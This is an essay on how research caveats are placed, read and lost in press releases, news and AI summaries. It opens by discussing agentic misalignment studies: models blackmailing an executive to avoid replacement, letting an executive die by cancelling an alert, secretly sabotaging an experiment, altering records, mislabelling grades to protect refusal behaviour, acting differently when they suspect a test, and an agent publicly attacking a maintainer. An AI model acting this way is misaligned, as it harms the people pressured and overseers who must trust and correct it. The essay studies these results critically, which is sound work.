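People often object to experiments like this one because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. Across 500 runs, the model called the situation real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real but only 6.5% of those it called a test. Anthropic suggests that its main results may therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in more realistic settings.

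The model's belief that the situation was real may not have caused the blackmail. A model already inclined towards blackmail in a particular run might also have been more inclined to call the situation real. Asking the model whether the situation was real also lowered the blackmail rate. Even if it had blackmailed the executive in every run where it gave no answer, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more in the versions without the question. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot be sure of any of these conclusions.

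"The scenario was artificial" is an incomplete caveat because readers also need to know which way each artificial feature is likely to push the result. In Anthropic's experiment, the lack of alternatives probably made blackmail more common than it would be in real use, while any suspicion by the model that it was being tested may have made blackmail less common. Anthropic gives the likely direction of the effect for the limited options, the concentrated information and the possible awareness of a test. It does not say which effects are larger, because the experiment did not measure that.

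For its most extreme scenario, Anthropic put the warnings next to the result, where readers are unlikely to miss them. In this scenario a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the models in the published results did so at least some of the time. Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived" in the text beside the result and says it does not think anyone would set up a current model this way. It repeats in the chart's caption that the environment is highly unrealistic.

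Anthropic first disclosed the blackmail in its report on the Claude 4 models, and it says this detail received widespread attention. It published the longer study afterwards to give "the full story". Many people had therefore heard that Claude would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down before they could read in detail how the researchers had closed off its other options.

### Is "no real-world instances" still true?

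Anthropic's statement about real use began with "so far" and described what the company knew in June 2025, so anyone who repeats it now needs to check whether it still holds. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that puts it in doubt. An autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, a program that gives AI models broad permissions to act for their users, submitted code to the software library matplotlib. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

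As in the experiment, the agent used a threat to someone's reputation to get its way. However, nobody was about to replace it, and its attack was public from the start, whereas the models in the experiment threatened to reveal a secret. Lynch and colleagues call the incident a "real-world warning sign". They do not say how far the agent's owner had shaped its behaviour, which matters in judging whether it acted on its own initiative. It is no longer safe to say flatly that nothing of the kind has happened outside the laboratory, but one incident does not support a rate such as 96%.

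The 2025 blackmail rates are also out of date. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 rates should not be quoted as the rates for current models.

### Caveats attached to each comparison

Lynch and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or did the research in one of its programmes, put their warnings much closer to their results. They state in the opening summary that the reported cases are simulated and "not real-world incidents". In the introduction, they ask readers to be cautious about the frequencies because they were searching for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They then explain what this means for individual charts.

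In one scenario, models worked as research assistants at an AI company and objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, Kimi K2.6 did something similar once and the rest never did. The 95% Wilson interval is about 34% to 74% for 11 of 20 runs and 0% to about 16% for 0 of 20, so the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the models that never sabotaged the work is unlikely to be due to chance.

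Lynch and colleagues nevertheless tell readers not to rank the models. They developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a scenario adjusted to another model might have led that model to sabotage the work instead. The interval does not account for this possibility. But the adjustment cannot fully explain the results, because Opus 4.5 never secretly sabotaged the experiment, although it openly interfered in 8 of 20 runs.

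Two other experiments show how using the charts as rankings could mislead readers. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In a grading experiment, where models had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. A reader might conclude that Claude models were among the most trustworthy from the first chart alone, or among the least trustworthy from the second alone.

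The researchers also state clearly which comparison the grading experiment supports. They had told the models that a label of "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to refuse similar requests. All the examples showed a Claude model refusing a request on ethical grounds, so other Claude models may have had a particular reason to protect that behaviour, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable. But when the researchers reversed the stated consequence and kept the examples the same, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, which is good evidence that the stated consequence influenced the labels. The caption of the main chart repeats the warning against ranking the models, so people who see the chart outside the paper are more likely to see the warning than if it were only in a paragraph at the end.

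### Position, wording and timing

The table compares the main warnings. "Early" means that the authors published the warning with the result.

| Warning | Where it stood | Did it name the misreading? | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition in METR's 2025 paper | In the paper, but missing from METR's tweets and blog, according to Marcus and Davis | Partly | Early |
| Kwa's note for METR | On a separate page | Yes | About nine months after the paper |
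| METR's 16-hour notice | On the chart | Only for precision | Early |
| "No real deployments" from Anthropic | In the highlights and introduction | Partly | With the full study, but after the first reports of blackmail |
| Anthropic's explanation of the forced choice | Mostly at the end | Yes | The same |
| The warning by Lynch and colleagues against ranking models | In the text and one chart's caption | Yes | Early |

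The METR case suggests that publishing a warning early is not enough. The paper attached a condition to its forecast from the start, but people shared the forecast without it. Kwa's later corrections were far more specific, but investors and companies were already using the chart in the ways he warned against. The 16-hour notice was early and in the right place, but it addressed only one of several misreadings.

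None of this shows what would have happened if METR had written its caveats differently. Its audience grew enormously between the paper and the notice, so more people could have misread the chart even if the warnings were working. The journalists who reported the caveats correctly may have done so because METR's staff spoke to them, not because of anything METR had published.

METR's next update took another approach to one of the limits Kwa had listed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states the difficulty of measurement in its title and adds tasks that require judgement, which the original chart had largely left out. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring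 philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reported in its headline that AI systems continue to gain on tasks with checkable answers but "Lag on Judgment". The article wrongly says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when Kwa gives six to seven months for the long-run trend. Four months is closer to the recent pace in Kwa's note, a sixfold rise in nine months. But the headline did include the main limit on what the chart measures, probably because METR had tested that limit and could report it as a result.

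## Do caveats change how readers judge a claim?

We cannot tell from the history of METR's chart how readers would have reacted to different warnings. Researchers in medicine and science communication have tested how caveats affect readers by randomly choosing which readers see one. Their results apply to AI research only by analogy.

### A limitations section in medical abstracts

The closest match to a required limitations section is a medical experiment on systematic reviews, papers that collect and assess the existing studies on a question. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz and colleagues (2014) took 30 published abstracts that favoured a treatment and made two versions of each. One version mentioned no limitations, and the other had one or two extra sentences just before the conclusion, beginning "This review is limited by".

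The researchers took the limitations from the full reviews. The added text had a median length of 27 words and typically described two problems, such as flaws in the underlying studies or a risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Both versions had the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "intervention A", so readers could not rely on what they already knew about a drug.

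The participants were 300 clinicians who had been corresponding authors of clinical trials. Each read one abstract, 150 with a limitations section and 150 without, and rated their confidence in the review's results from 0 to 10. They did not know that the experiment was about limitations. Mean confidence was 4.6 without the section and 4.4 with it, a difference of 0.2 (95% interval −0.4 to 0.7, where a positive number means that the limitations lowered confidence). Answers to four further questions, including how much the treatment would benefit patients, also showed no clear difference.

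### What the null result rules out

The data fit anything from an average drop of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4. Yavchitz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop of one point, and their result makes a drop that large unlikely among readers like these. A drop of half a point remains possible. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly

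n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

readers in each group, where d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of 2.5, so one point gives d = 0.4 and about 131 readers per group. Half a point gives d = 0.2 and about 525 per group, more than three times as many as took part.

The result also doesn't show that the clinicians ignored the limitations. Suppose an expert would rate her confidence at 4.4 for a review with such problems and 6.4 for one without them, and expects nine reviews out of ten to have them. If an abstract mentions no limitations, her rating should be 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 4.6. Once she reads the limitations section, it should fall to 4.4, a drop of only 0.2 even though she has taken full account of the caveat. A reader who would give the same two ratings but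 expects problems in one review out of ten would start at 6.2 and drop by 1.8.

These numbers are invented, but Yavchitz and colleagues offer a similar explanation. About half of their participants had worked on a systematic review, and confidence was low in both groups. None of the five questions asked whether readers had noticed the limitations or had already assumed them, so the trial cannot show whether experts learned nothing new from the limitations sentence or skipped it.

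The form of the caveat may matter as well. The researchers added neutral, factual sentences before a conclusion that favoured the treatment, but did not change the conclusion itself. Readers had to work out what a small sample or missing studies meant for that conclusion. The trial therefore provides little evidence about scope statements, which make the consequence explicit. Only 6% of invited clinicians took part, and the researchers caution against extending the result to less expert readers or to abstracts of other kinds of study.

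### Changing the conclusion itself

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, ran a similar trial on spin. They chose reports of cancer trials in which the main outcome was not statistically significant but the abstract's conclusion made the treatment look better than the results did. Half of the 300 clinicians read an original abstract, and the other half read a version the researchers had rewritten to remove the spin.

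Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale of 0 to 10 (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected that impression. They rated the trial itself 0.59 points less rigorous, but the published abstract gives a confidence interval that includes zero and a p-value of 0.034 for this result, so one of them must be wrong. If the lower rating is real, these clinicians thought better of the treatment even though they sensed a weakness in the trial.

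There is only weak evidence that spin sways experts while limitations sections don't. On the most similar question, about benefit to patients, Yavchitz and colleagues found a difference of 0.1, with an interval of −0.4 to 0.7. The two trials' estimates differ by about 0.6 points, with a rough 95% interval of −0.2 to 1.5, so chance could account for the whole gap.

The effect of spin looks much larger among people without medical training. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, 2019) reports tests in which patients and caregivers read news stories about drug research. For stories about large, late-stage trials, readers rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it. The difference was 1.8 points for early trials in people and 1.7 for laboratory and animal research. Expertise may not be the only reason for the larger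 effect, since these participants read news stories rather than abstracts, but the result fits the idea that people with less background knowledge depend more on the text.

### Caveats at the end of a news story

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest effects. In the first experiment, 83 people recruited online read nine short stories adapted from university press releases. After each story, they rated how confident the researchers were, from 0 to 100. Three stories had no caveat. Three ended with a general one, such as a statement that the scientists emphasised the need for more research before generalising. The other three added a specific reason, for example that the task was simple and left out parts of the ability in question.

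The general caveat, a sentence that could have appeared in almost any story, lowered the rating by 13.6 points (0.90 standard deviations). The specific caveat, which gave a reason, lowered it by 18.9 points (1.18 standard deviations). The general caveat's effect was nearly three quarters as large.

In a second experiment, presenting a statement as a caveat lowered readers' ratings even when the statement was not a limitation and gave no reason for caution. In a story claiming that testosterone reduces empathy, readers learned that "one caveat" was that the hormone also increased activity in a part of the brain involved in recognising faces. This lowered the rating by 6.3 points. The rating did not fall when the same fact was introduced with "In an exciting development".

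The effects in these experiments were probably larger than most caveats would have in ordinary reading, for three reasons. The caveat was always in the last block of text, and the question came on the next screen. Each person saw stories with and without caveats, which made the difference easy to notice, whereas the clinicians in the medical trials read only one abstract each. The question was also about the researchers' confidence, and a sentence about what the scientists emphasised nearly gives the answer. Someone could correctly report that the researchers were cautious and still believe that testosterone reduces empathy.

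Bott and colleagues say they do not know whether people remember caveats or whether caveats change decisions, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. They are optimistic because, in earlier work they cite, hedges such as "may" affected whether readers thought one thing caused another.

Their third experiment came closer to normal reading by giving 98 people aged 18 to 25 complete press releases, with the original caveats either left in or removed. Readers judged the researchers to be less confident, by 0.36 standard deviations, when the caveats were left in. The choice of story mattered about as much (0.40), and researchers seemed more confident when the topic was appealing and the message simple. A writer who simplifies a story but keeps its caveat may therefore leave readers with roughly the same impression of certainty as before.

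The caveats did not make the stories less interesting. When the researchers combined the ratings from three experiments, the difference was 0.05 standard deviations and not significant. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* also reports no evidence that caveats reduce news coverage.

### Ranges, sentences and the word "estimated"

How much readers trust a number depends on whether doubt about it is stated as a range or in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read one figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying that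 there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (−0.03) and fell slightly with a sentence (−0.21). *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for ranges, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

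The vaguer statement therefore reduced trust more than the precise one. The range in the first experiment was within about 5% of the estimate, so readers who saw it had good reason to keep trusting the figure, while those who saw the vaguer statement couldn't tell whether the error might be 5% or 50%. A vague caveat can make people more cautious than the evidence warrants, which harms both authors and readers.

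Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than readers who saw "116,000". The word "around" also failed to convey uncertainty in a later experiment on migration. Adding "estimated" therefore protects the author from a charge of false precision without making readers less sure of the figure.

Readers were also poor at judging how much uncertainty a range expressed. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and neither change had a clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants saw only one range and may not have known what counted as wide for an unemployment figure. Comparing several ranges might have helped.

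The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. One version of the article said that the rate had risen from 3.8% to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of this version considered the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw no range did (d = 0.19), and trusted it about as much. The range included 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen. The researchers did not ask whether readers had drawn that conclusion, although it was the most important one they could have drawn from the range.

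People's politics made little difference to how they reacted to uncertainty in these experiments. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with, but the added uncertainty affected them much as it did everyone else.

### Do authors lose credibility?

Caveats can make readers trust researchers more, though authors may leave them out for fear that readers will think less of them. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) had 910 undergraduates read news articles about cancer research that varied in how much uncertainty they contained and who expressed it. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the articles contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who did the study rather than to outside scientists. This may be because people seem more honest when they volunteer a weakness in their own work.

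Later summaries of the evidence suggest that such a benefit is unusual or very small. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results individually, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge increased credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this would move an average rating from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They found no significant effect on attitudes.

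*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* covers 48 experiments and attributes most findings of harm, such as lower credibility, to studies that presented uncertainty as conflict among scientists. Guo and colleagues also found a small negative effect for disagreement (−0.12). A caveat such as "we tested only one model" describes a gap in the evidence, not a dispute between experts. Experiments on admitted limitations therefore don't predict how readers will react when a rival says that the whole method is worthless.

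An average close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. In their earlier review, van der Bles and colleagues describe a re-analysis of several studies in which officials gave a range for an environmental health risk. Depending on the study, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A single reader may also see a scientist who admits a weakness as more honest but less skilled. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* warns, based on experiments in risk communication, that lay people may attribute admitted uncertainty to a lack of expertise.

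These experiments do not show whether conference reviewers penalise papers that admit limitations, because the participants were not deciding whether to accept a paper or comparing it with competing submissions.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results on a common scale. Negative numbers mean that the more cautious text lowered the judgement. Numbers marked "about" are converted from the published means and intervals. Comparisons between rows are rough because the study designs differ.

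| Experiment | Readers | More cautious text | Judgement | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavchitz and colleagues | Clinicians | Limitations section in an abstract | Confidence in the results | about −0.1 |
| Boutron and colleagues | Clinicians | Abstract without spin | Benefit of the treatment | about −0.25 |
| Boutron | Patients and caregivers | News story without spin | Benefit of the treatment | about −0.7 to −0.9 |
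| Bott and colleagues | General public | Specific caveat after a short story | Researchers' confidence | −1.18 |
| Bott and colleagues | Young adults | Original caveats in press releases | Researchers' confidence | −0.36 |
| van der Bles and colleagues | General public | Sentence about uncertainty | Trust in the number | −0.55 |
| van der Bles and colleagues | General public | Numerical range | Trust in the number | −0.15 |
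| van der Bles and colleagues | General public | Numerical range | Trust in the source | −0.03 |

Much of the variation in results is probably due to researchers asking readers different questions. Caveats have a large effect on whether readers notice that an author is being cautious, a smaller effect on how much they trust the claim, and almost none on their opinion of the author.

Expertise is the next most plausible explanation, because the effects of spin were about three times as large among patients as among clinicians. But the patients read news stories and the clinicians read abstracts, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the readers. A proper test would give both groups the same text.

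The evidence on giving reasons is better because Bott and colleagues compared general and specific caveats within one experiment. Adding a reason increased the effect of a general caveat by 0.36 standard deviations. Van der Bles and colleagues compared ranges, sentences and single words on similar readers, so the differences they found between formats are more trustworthy than those between rows of the table.

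The caveat's position is the least certain factor. The clinicians read the limitations shortly before an unchanged conclusion, while Bott's readers read the caveat last. That could explain why only Bott's readers reacted strongly, but the two experiments differ in nearly everything else. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to move the same caveat around the same text and ask the same question each time.

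### What transfers to AI research

Machine learning researchers who read a conference paper are like the clinicians. They already expect a team to have tested only some models and languages, which is what NLP limitations sections most often disclose, so these statements should have little effect on their confidence even if they read every word. A disclosure they could not have predicted, such as a scoring program that miscounted some results, should have more effect. Journalists and policymakers are probably more like the patients, in that they can learn more from a caveat and be harmed more by a spun conclusion.

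The spin trials also suggest that authors should correct the main claim before adding a caveat. In the invented office study, readers would have much less to correct in "One model deleted a file in 30 of 100 runs of a staged scenario" than in a sweeping claim followed by a caveat.

Readers who see METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for a time horizon would probably consider the estimate less certain than if they saw a single dot. It is doubtful that they would grasp how much less certain it is, given that people in the experiments on ranges barely responded when the unemployment range doubled. A chart might work better than a single range in a sentence, since it can also show the narrower intervals of older models.

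The analogy is weakest for doubts that can't be expressed as a range, such as whether the contrived blackmail scenario provides any evidence about real use. According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, a public health study, little is known about how people respond to deeper uncertainties that are hard to quantify.

AI researchers could test their own caveats more thoroughly than medical researchers usually can, because they can often check whether readers reached the right conclusion. For example, they could take people who don't know the blackmail study and show them its first chart, which covers only five of the 16 models. Some readers would also see a warning that other models behaved differently. All of them would then predict the rates for the remaining 11 models. Comparing those predictions with the published rates would show whether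 the warning made them more accurate or only lower.

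## Do caveats survive in press releases, news stories and AI summaries?

In these experiments, researchers showed participants the caveat directly, but many people who hear about a study never open the paper. A caveat reaches them only if a press officer includes it in the press release and a journalist keeps it in the story, or if an AI chatbot keeps it in a summary. The best evidence on press releases and news comes from health research in Britain, and the main study of AI summaries used mostly medical papers, so these findings apply to AI research only by analogy.

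### From the paper to the press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the article: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from studies that had found only correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

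A separate scale for causal claims ranked "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" low, "might increase cancer risk" higher and "increases cancer risk" highest. Deleting "might" from a paper's claim therefore counted as exaggeration, even if the press release copied every other word.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if it did not |
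|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers express the link between releases and stories as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release and 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, after any other release. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about people.

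By these figures, about seven in ten of the stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a press release with the same exaggeration, which gives a rough idea of where it started. In the other three in ten, the exaggeration appeared only after the press release.

Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mainly responsible, because universities rarely issue a press release without their approval. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said their own releases were exaggerated. The exaggeration may also start earlier, in the journal abstract. Sumner and colleagues cite a study of randomised trials in which only four news stories contained spin that was missing from the abstract. A press officer working from an abstract would find few limitations to pass on, since ter Riet and colleagues found them in only 16 of 300 medical abstracts.

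The link between releases and stories is a correlation. The press officer and the journalist could each have exaggerated independently because the finding was dramatic. Using the article as the baseline also doesn't show whether the article itself claimed too much or was too cautious.

### From the press release to the news story

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to change the news by editing press releases before they went out. Nine UK press offices at universities, journals and funders took part, and the analysis covered 312 releases and 2,257 news items. The researchers assigned each release at random to one of four groups:

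- In the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with words such as "may" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments.
- In the second, they added a statement about cause, for example that an observational study could not show that wine had caused the extra cancers.
- In the third, they suggested both changes.
- In the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

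Press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions.

News items contained a statement about cause 20% of the time when the published release had one, and less than 1% of the time when it did not. This comparison groups releases by their final wording, so it loses the benefit of random assignment. In the groups the researchers had originally assigned, the figures were 15% and 10%, a difference that chance could explain.

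The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up too similar. Press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements, and some releases in the other groups already had one. About 40% of releases in the groups that received the suggestion contained a statement about cause, compared with 17% in the others, so the suggestion changed only about 23 releases in every hundred. The share of news items with a statement rose by 5 percentage points. Dividing 5 by 23 suggests that adding the statement to a release raises that share by about 22 points, which is close to the 20% from the direct comparison but very imprecise.

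Even when the press release included the statement, journalists left it out of about four in five news items. They kept cautious wording in headlines more often. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it was not. A journalist can delete a separate caveat without changing the rest of the story, but has to rewrite a cautious main claim to make it stronger.

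Caveats can be lost when press offices write releases and again when journalists write stories, and the losses multiply. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases about observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause. If journalists kept a fifth of those caveats, fewer than 2% of stories would have had one. By the end of the trial, about half of the releases had one. At the same rate, about 10% of stories would too, so most readers still wouldn't see the caveat despite the large improvement in releases.

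Part of that improvement happened without the researchers' help. More than 30% of the draft releases on observational studies contained the caveat before anyone suggested it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a related improvement after the 2014 study appeared. The 2014 study may have influenced press offices, but they may also have been changing for other reasons.

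### Do caveats cost coverage?

Sumner and colleagues found little sign that caveats make journalists lose interest in a press release, though press officers may leave them out because they expect this. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 69% led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those without, although the interval for the difference ran from slightly below zero to 35 percentage points. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated releases and 50% of the others received coverage, a difference that could be due to chance.

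In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 66% of press releases that contained a caveat about cause made the news, compared with 52% of those that did not. But press officers may add caveats more often when they expect a study to attract attention. In the randomised comparison, the difference was small and in the other direction, with 53% of releases making the news when a caveat was suggested and 56% when it was not.

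That difference was not statistically significant, but the published interval allows for a fall from 56% to about 50%. The suggestion changed the content of fewer than a quarter of the releases, so the effect of each added caveat could be several times larger. The studies give press officers no good reason to fear caveats, but they don't establish that caveats are harmless.

### Telling journalists what not to write

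Authors can also address journalists directly, as Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab did in 2025 after releasing *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. In the study, 54 people aged 18 to 39 wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the lowest brain engagement.

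*FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025) opens with the question of whether language models are making people "dumber". The researchers answer "No!" and ask journalists in particular to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". The programmer Simon Willison copied this answer onto his blog on 21 June (Willison, 2025). His copy has a shorter list than the current page because the researchers have since added "passivity", "trimming" and a further set of phrases that includes "brain scans" and "terrifying findings".

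The coverage did not follow the list. The headline *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) appeared three days after Willison's post, although "harm" was already on the list. The Daily Mail told readers that ChatGPT "could make you stupid", according to the blog post *Using ChatGPT weakens memory and intellectual autonomy* (2025). The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* was more careful, reporting that headlines about AI making people stupid and lazy had gone viral and that researchers had drawn no hard conclusions.

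Some of these headlines may have appeared before the FAQ, which Make Tech Easier describes as a response to claims already circulating. It's therefore impossible to tell how many journalists read the FAQ or changed their wording because of it.

The FAQ lists words to avoid but doesn't explain which conclusions the study fails to support, a weakness that better timing would not have fixed. Instead, it refers readers to the limitations in the paper and on the project's website. A journalist could follow the list and still mislead readers, as The Decoder did with the headline *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*, which contains none of the listed words.

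Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, came closer to stating the study's scope in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quotes. He wrote that students told to use a language model were less engaged with their essays, and that this has some bearing on learning but doesn't show whether such models make people dumber overall. He also called a line in the paper's own abstract "very misleading".

Kosmyna also went beyond the data in an interview with TIME, saying that introducing ChatGPT in kindergartens would be "absolutely bad and detrimental" because developing brains were at the highest risk. She may be right, but the study included nobody under 18. Journalists who heard this from the lead author had less reason to be cautious than the FAQ suggests.

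The page also includes a complaint that many people, including the media, had used language models to summarise the paper. A journalist who relies on such a summary may miss a caveat that the model left out.

### How AI summaries broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models describe results more broadly than the original authors do. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two researchers then checked the conclusions in each text for three features:

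1. **Generics.** A claim about particular patients becomes a claim about a whole category. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without the dose, the duration or the comparison.
2. **Present tense.** A report of what happened in a study becomes a statement about what happens in general. In one summary, a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats became a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them.
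3. **Advice.** A description becomes a recommendation. One abstract said that its results supported using the Mediterranean diet for a group of patients, and the summary said that the diet "should be considered".

The researchers called a text "generalised" if its conclusions had at least one of these features. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many more of the summaries were generalised, both with a plain request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

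| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The study's most quoted result, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the three rows above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 20 more generalised texts than the originals.

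Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. A simpler possibility is that a model may treat the instruction as a request to avoid false statements. "Dulaglutide is effective" is not obviously false, so the instruction would not clearly require restoring the missing conditions.

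Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, helped more. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. This is of little use to most people, because many chatbot apps do not let users change the temperature.

For the full articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with summaries that medical experts wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This average again combines very different results. The published coefficients give an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, and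 about 29 for DeepSeek.

If 30% of the expert summaries had contained generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is a little over twice as many, not nearly five times as many. The comparison sets a high standard for the models, since experts writing for doctors have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office.

### What the measure leaves out

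Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, and did not check whether the summaries retained the limitations. The two can come apart. Consider two summaries of the invented office study:

- "Language models delete files to avoid being replaced, although the researchers tested only one."
- "The model deleted the file in 30 of 100 runs."

The first includes the main limitation but would still count as generalised. The second would count as faithful even though it doesn't mention that the researchers had staged the scenario.

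The measure also depends heavily on tense. In the detailed results for the older models, under every prompt, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. A model that usually writes in the present tense would therefore score badly. Changing the tense is a smaller fault than inventing a recommendation, but it still matters, because earlier research that Peters and Chin-Yee cite suggests that the present tense makes a claim sound less tied to one sample.

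A direct test would record whether a summary mentions the paper's main limitation and whether the summary's conclusion is consistent with that limitation. NLP papers would suit this test well because almost all of them now list limitations under a separate heading.

Publicity for the study broadened its results too. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted conclusions that were broader than the original text and had not judged whether the evidence supported them. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used only 600 summaries,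 and none came from Llama. At least part of this detail was already missing from the paper's abstract, which gave the fivefold figure without saying which models it covered.

### Tests of newer models

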